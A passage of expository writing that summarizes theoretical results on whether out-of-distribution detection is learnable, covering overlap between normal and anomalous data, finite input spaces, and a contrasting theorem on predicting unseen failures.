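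Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove general results of this kind in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. They call detection learnable if, as the normal training data grow, the detector's error approaches the lowest its family of classifiers can achieve, whichever of the permitted anomaly distributions is the real one. Their theory covers normal data with or without several labelled classes. They show that generally no training method can meet this standard if some permitted distributions overlap with the normal data, as in the example. They also prove that meeting it can be impossible without any overlap, when there are infinitely many possible inputs and the family of classifiers is too limited.

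They also show that detection is learnable when there is a single normal class, a finite number of possible inputs and no overlap between normal and anomalous inputs, provided the detector can represent every possible division of the inputs. The detector can then accept exactly the inputs that occurred in training and reject all others. This works once the training data include every possible normal input, which no collection of photographs will ever do.

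The theorem of Lau and colleagues doesn't contradict these results, because it assumes that future anomalies follow the mixture of known anomalies and noise. Known anomalies can support part of this assumption, but we can't use them to predict where a failure that has never happened will lie.
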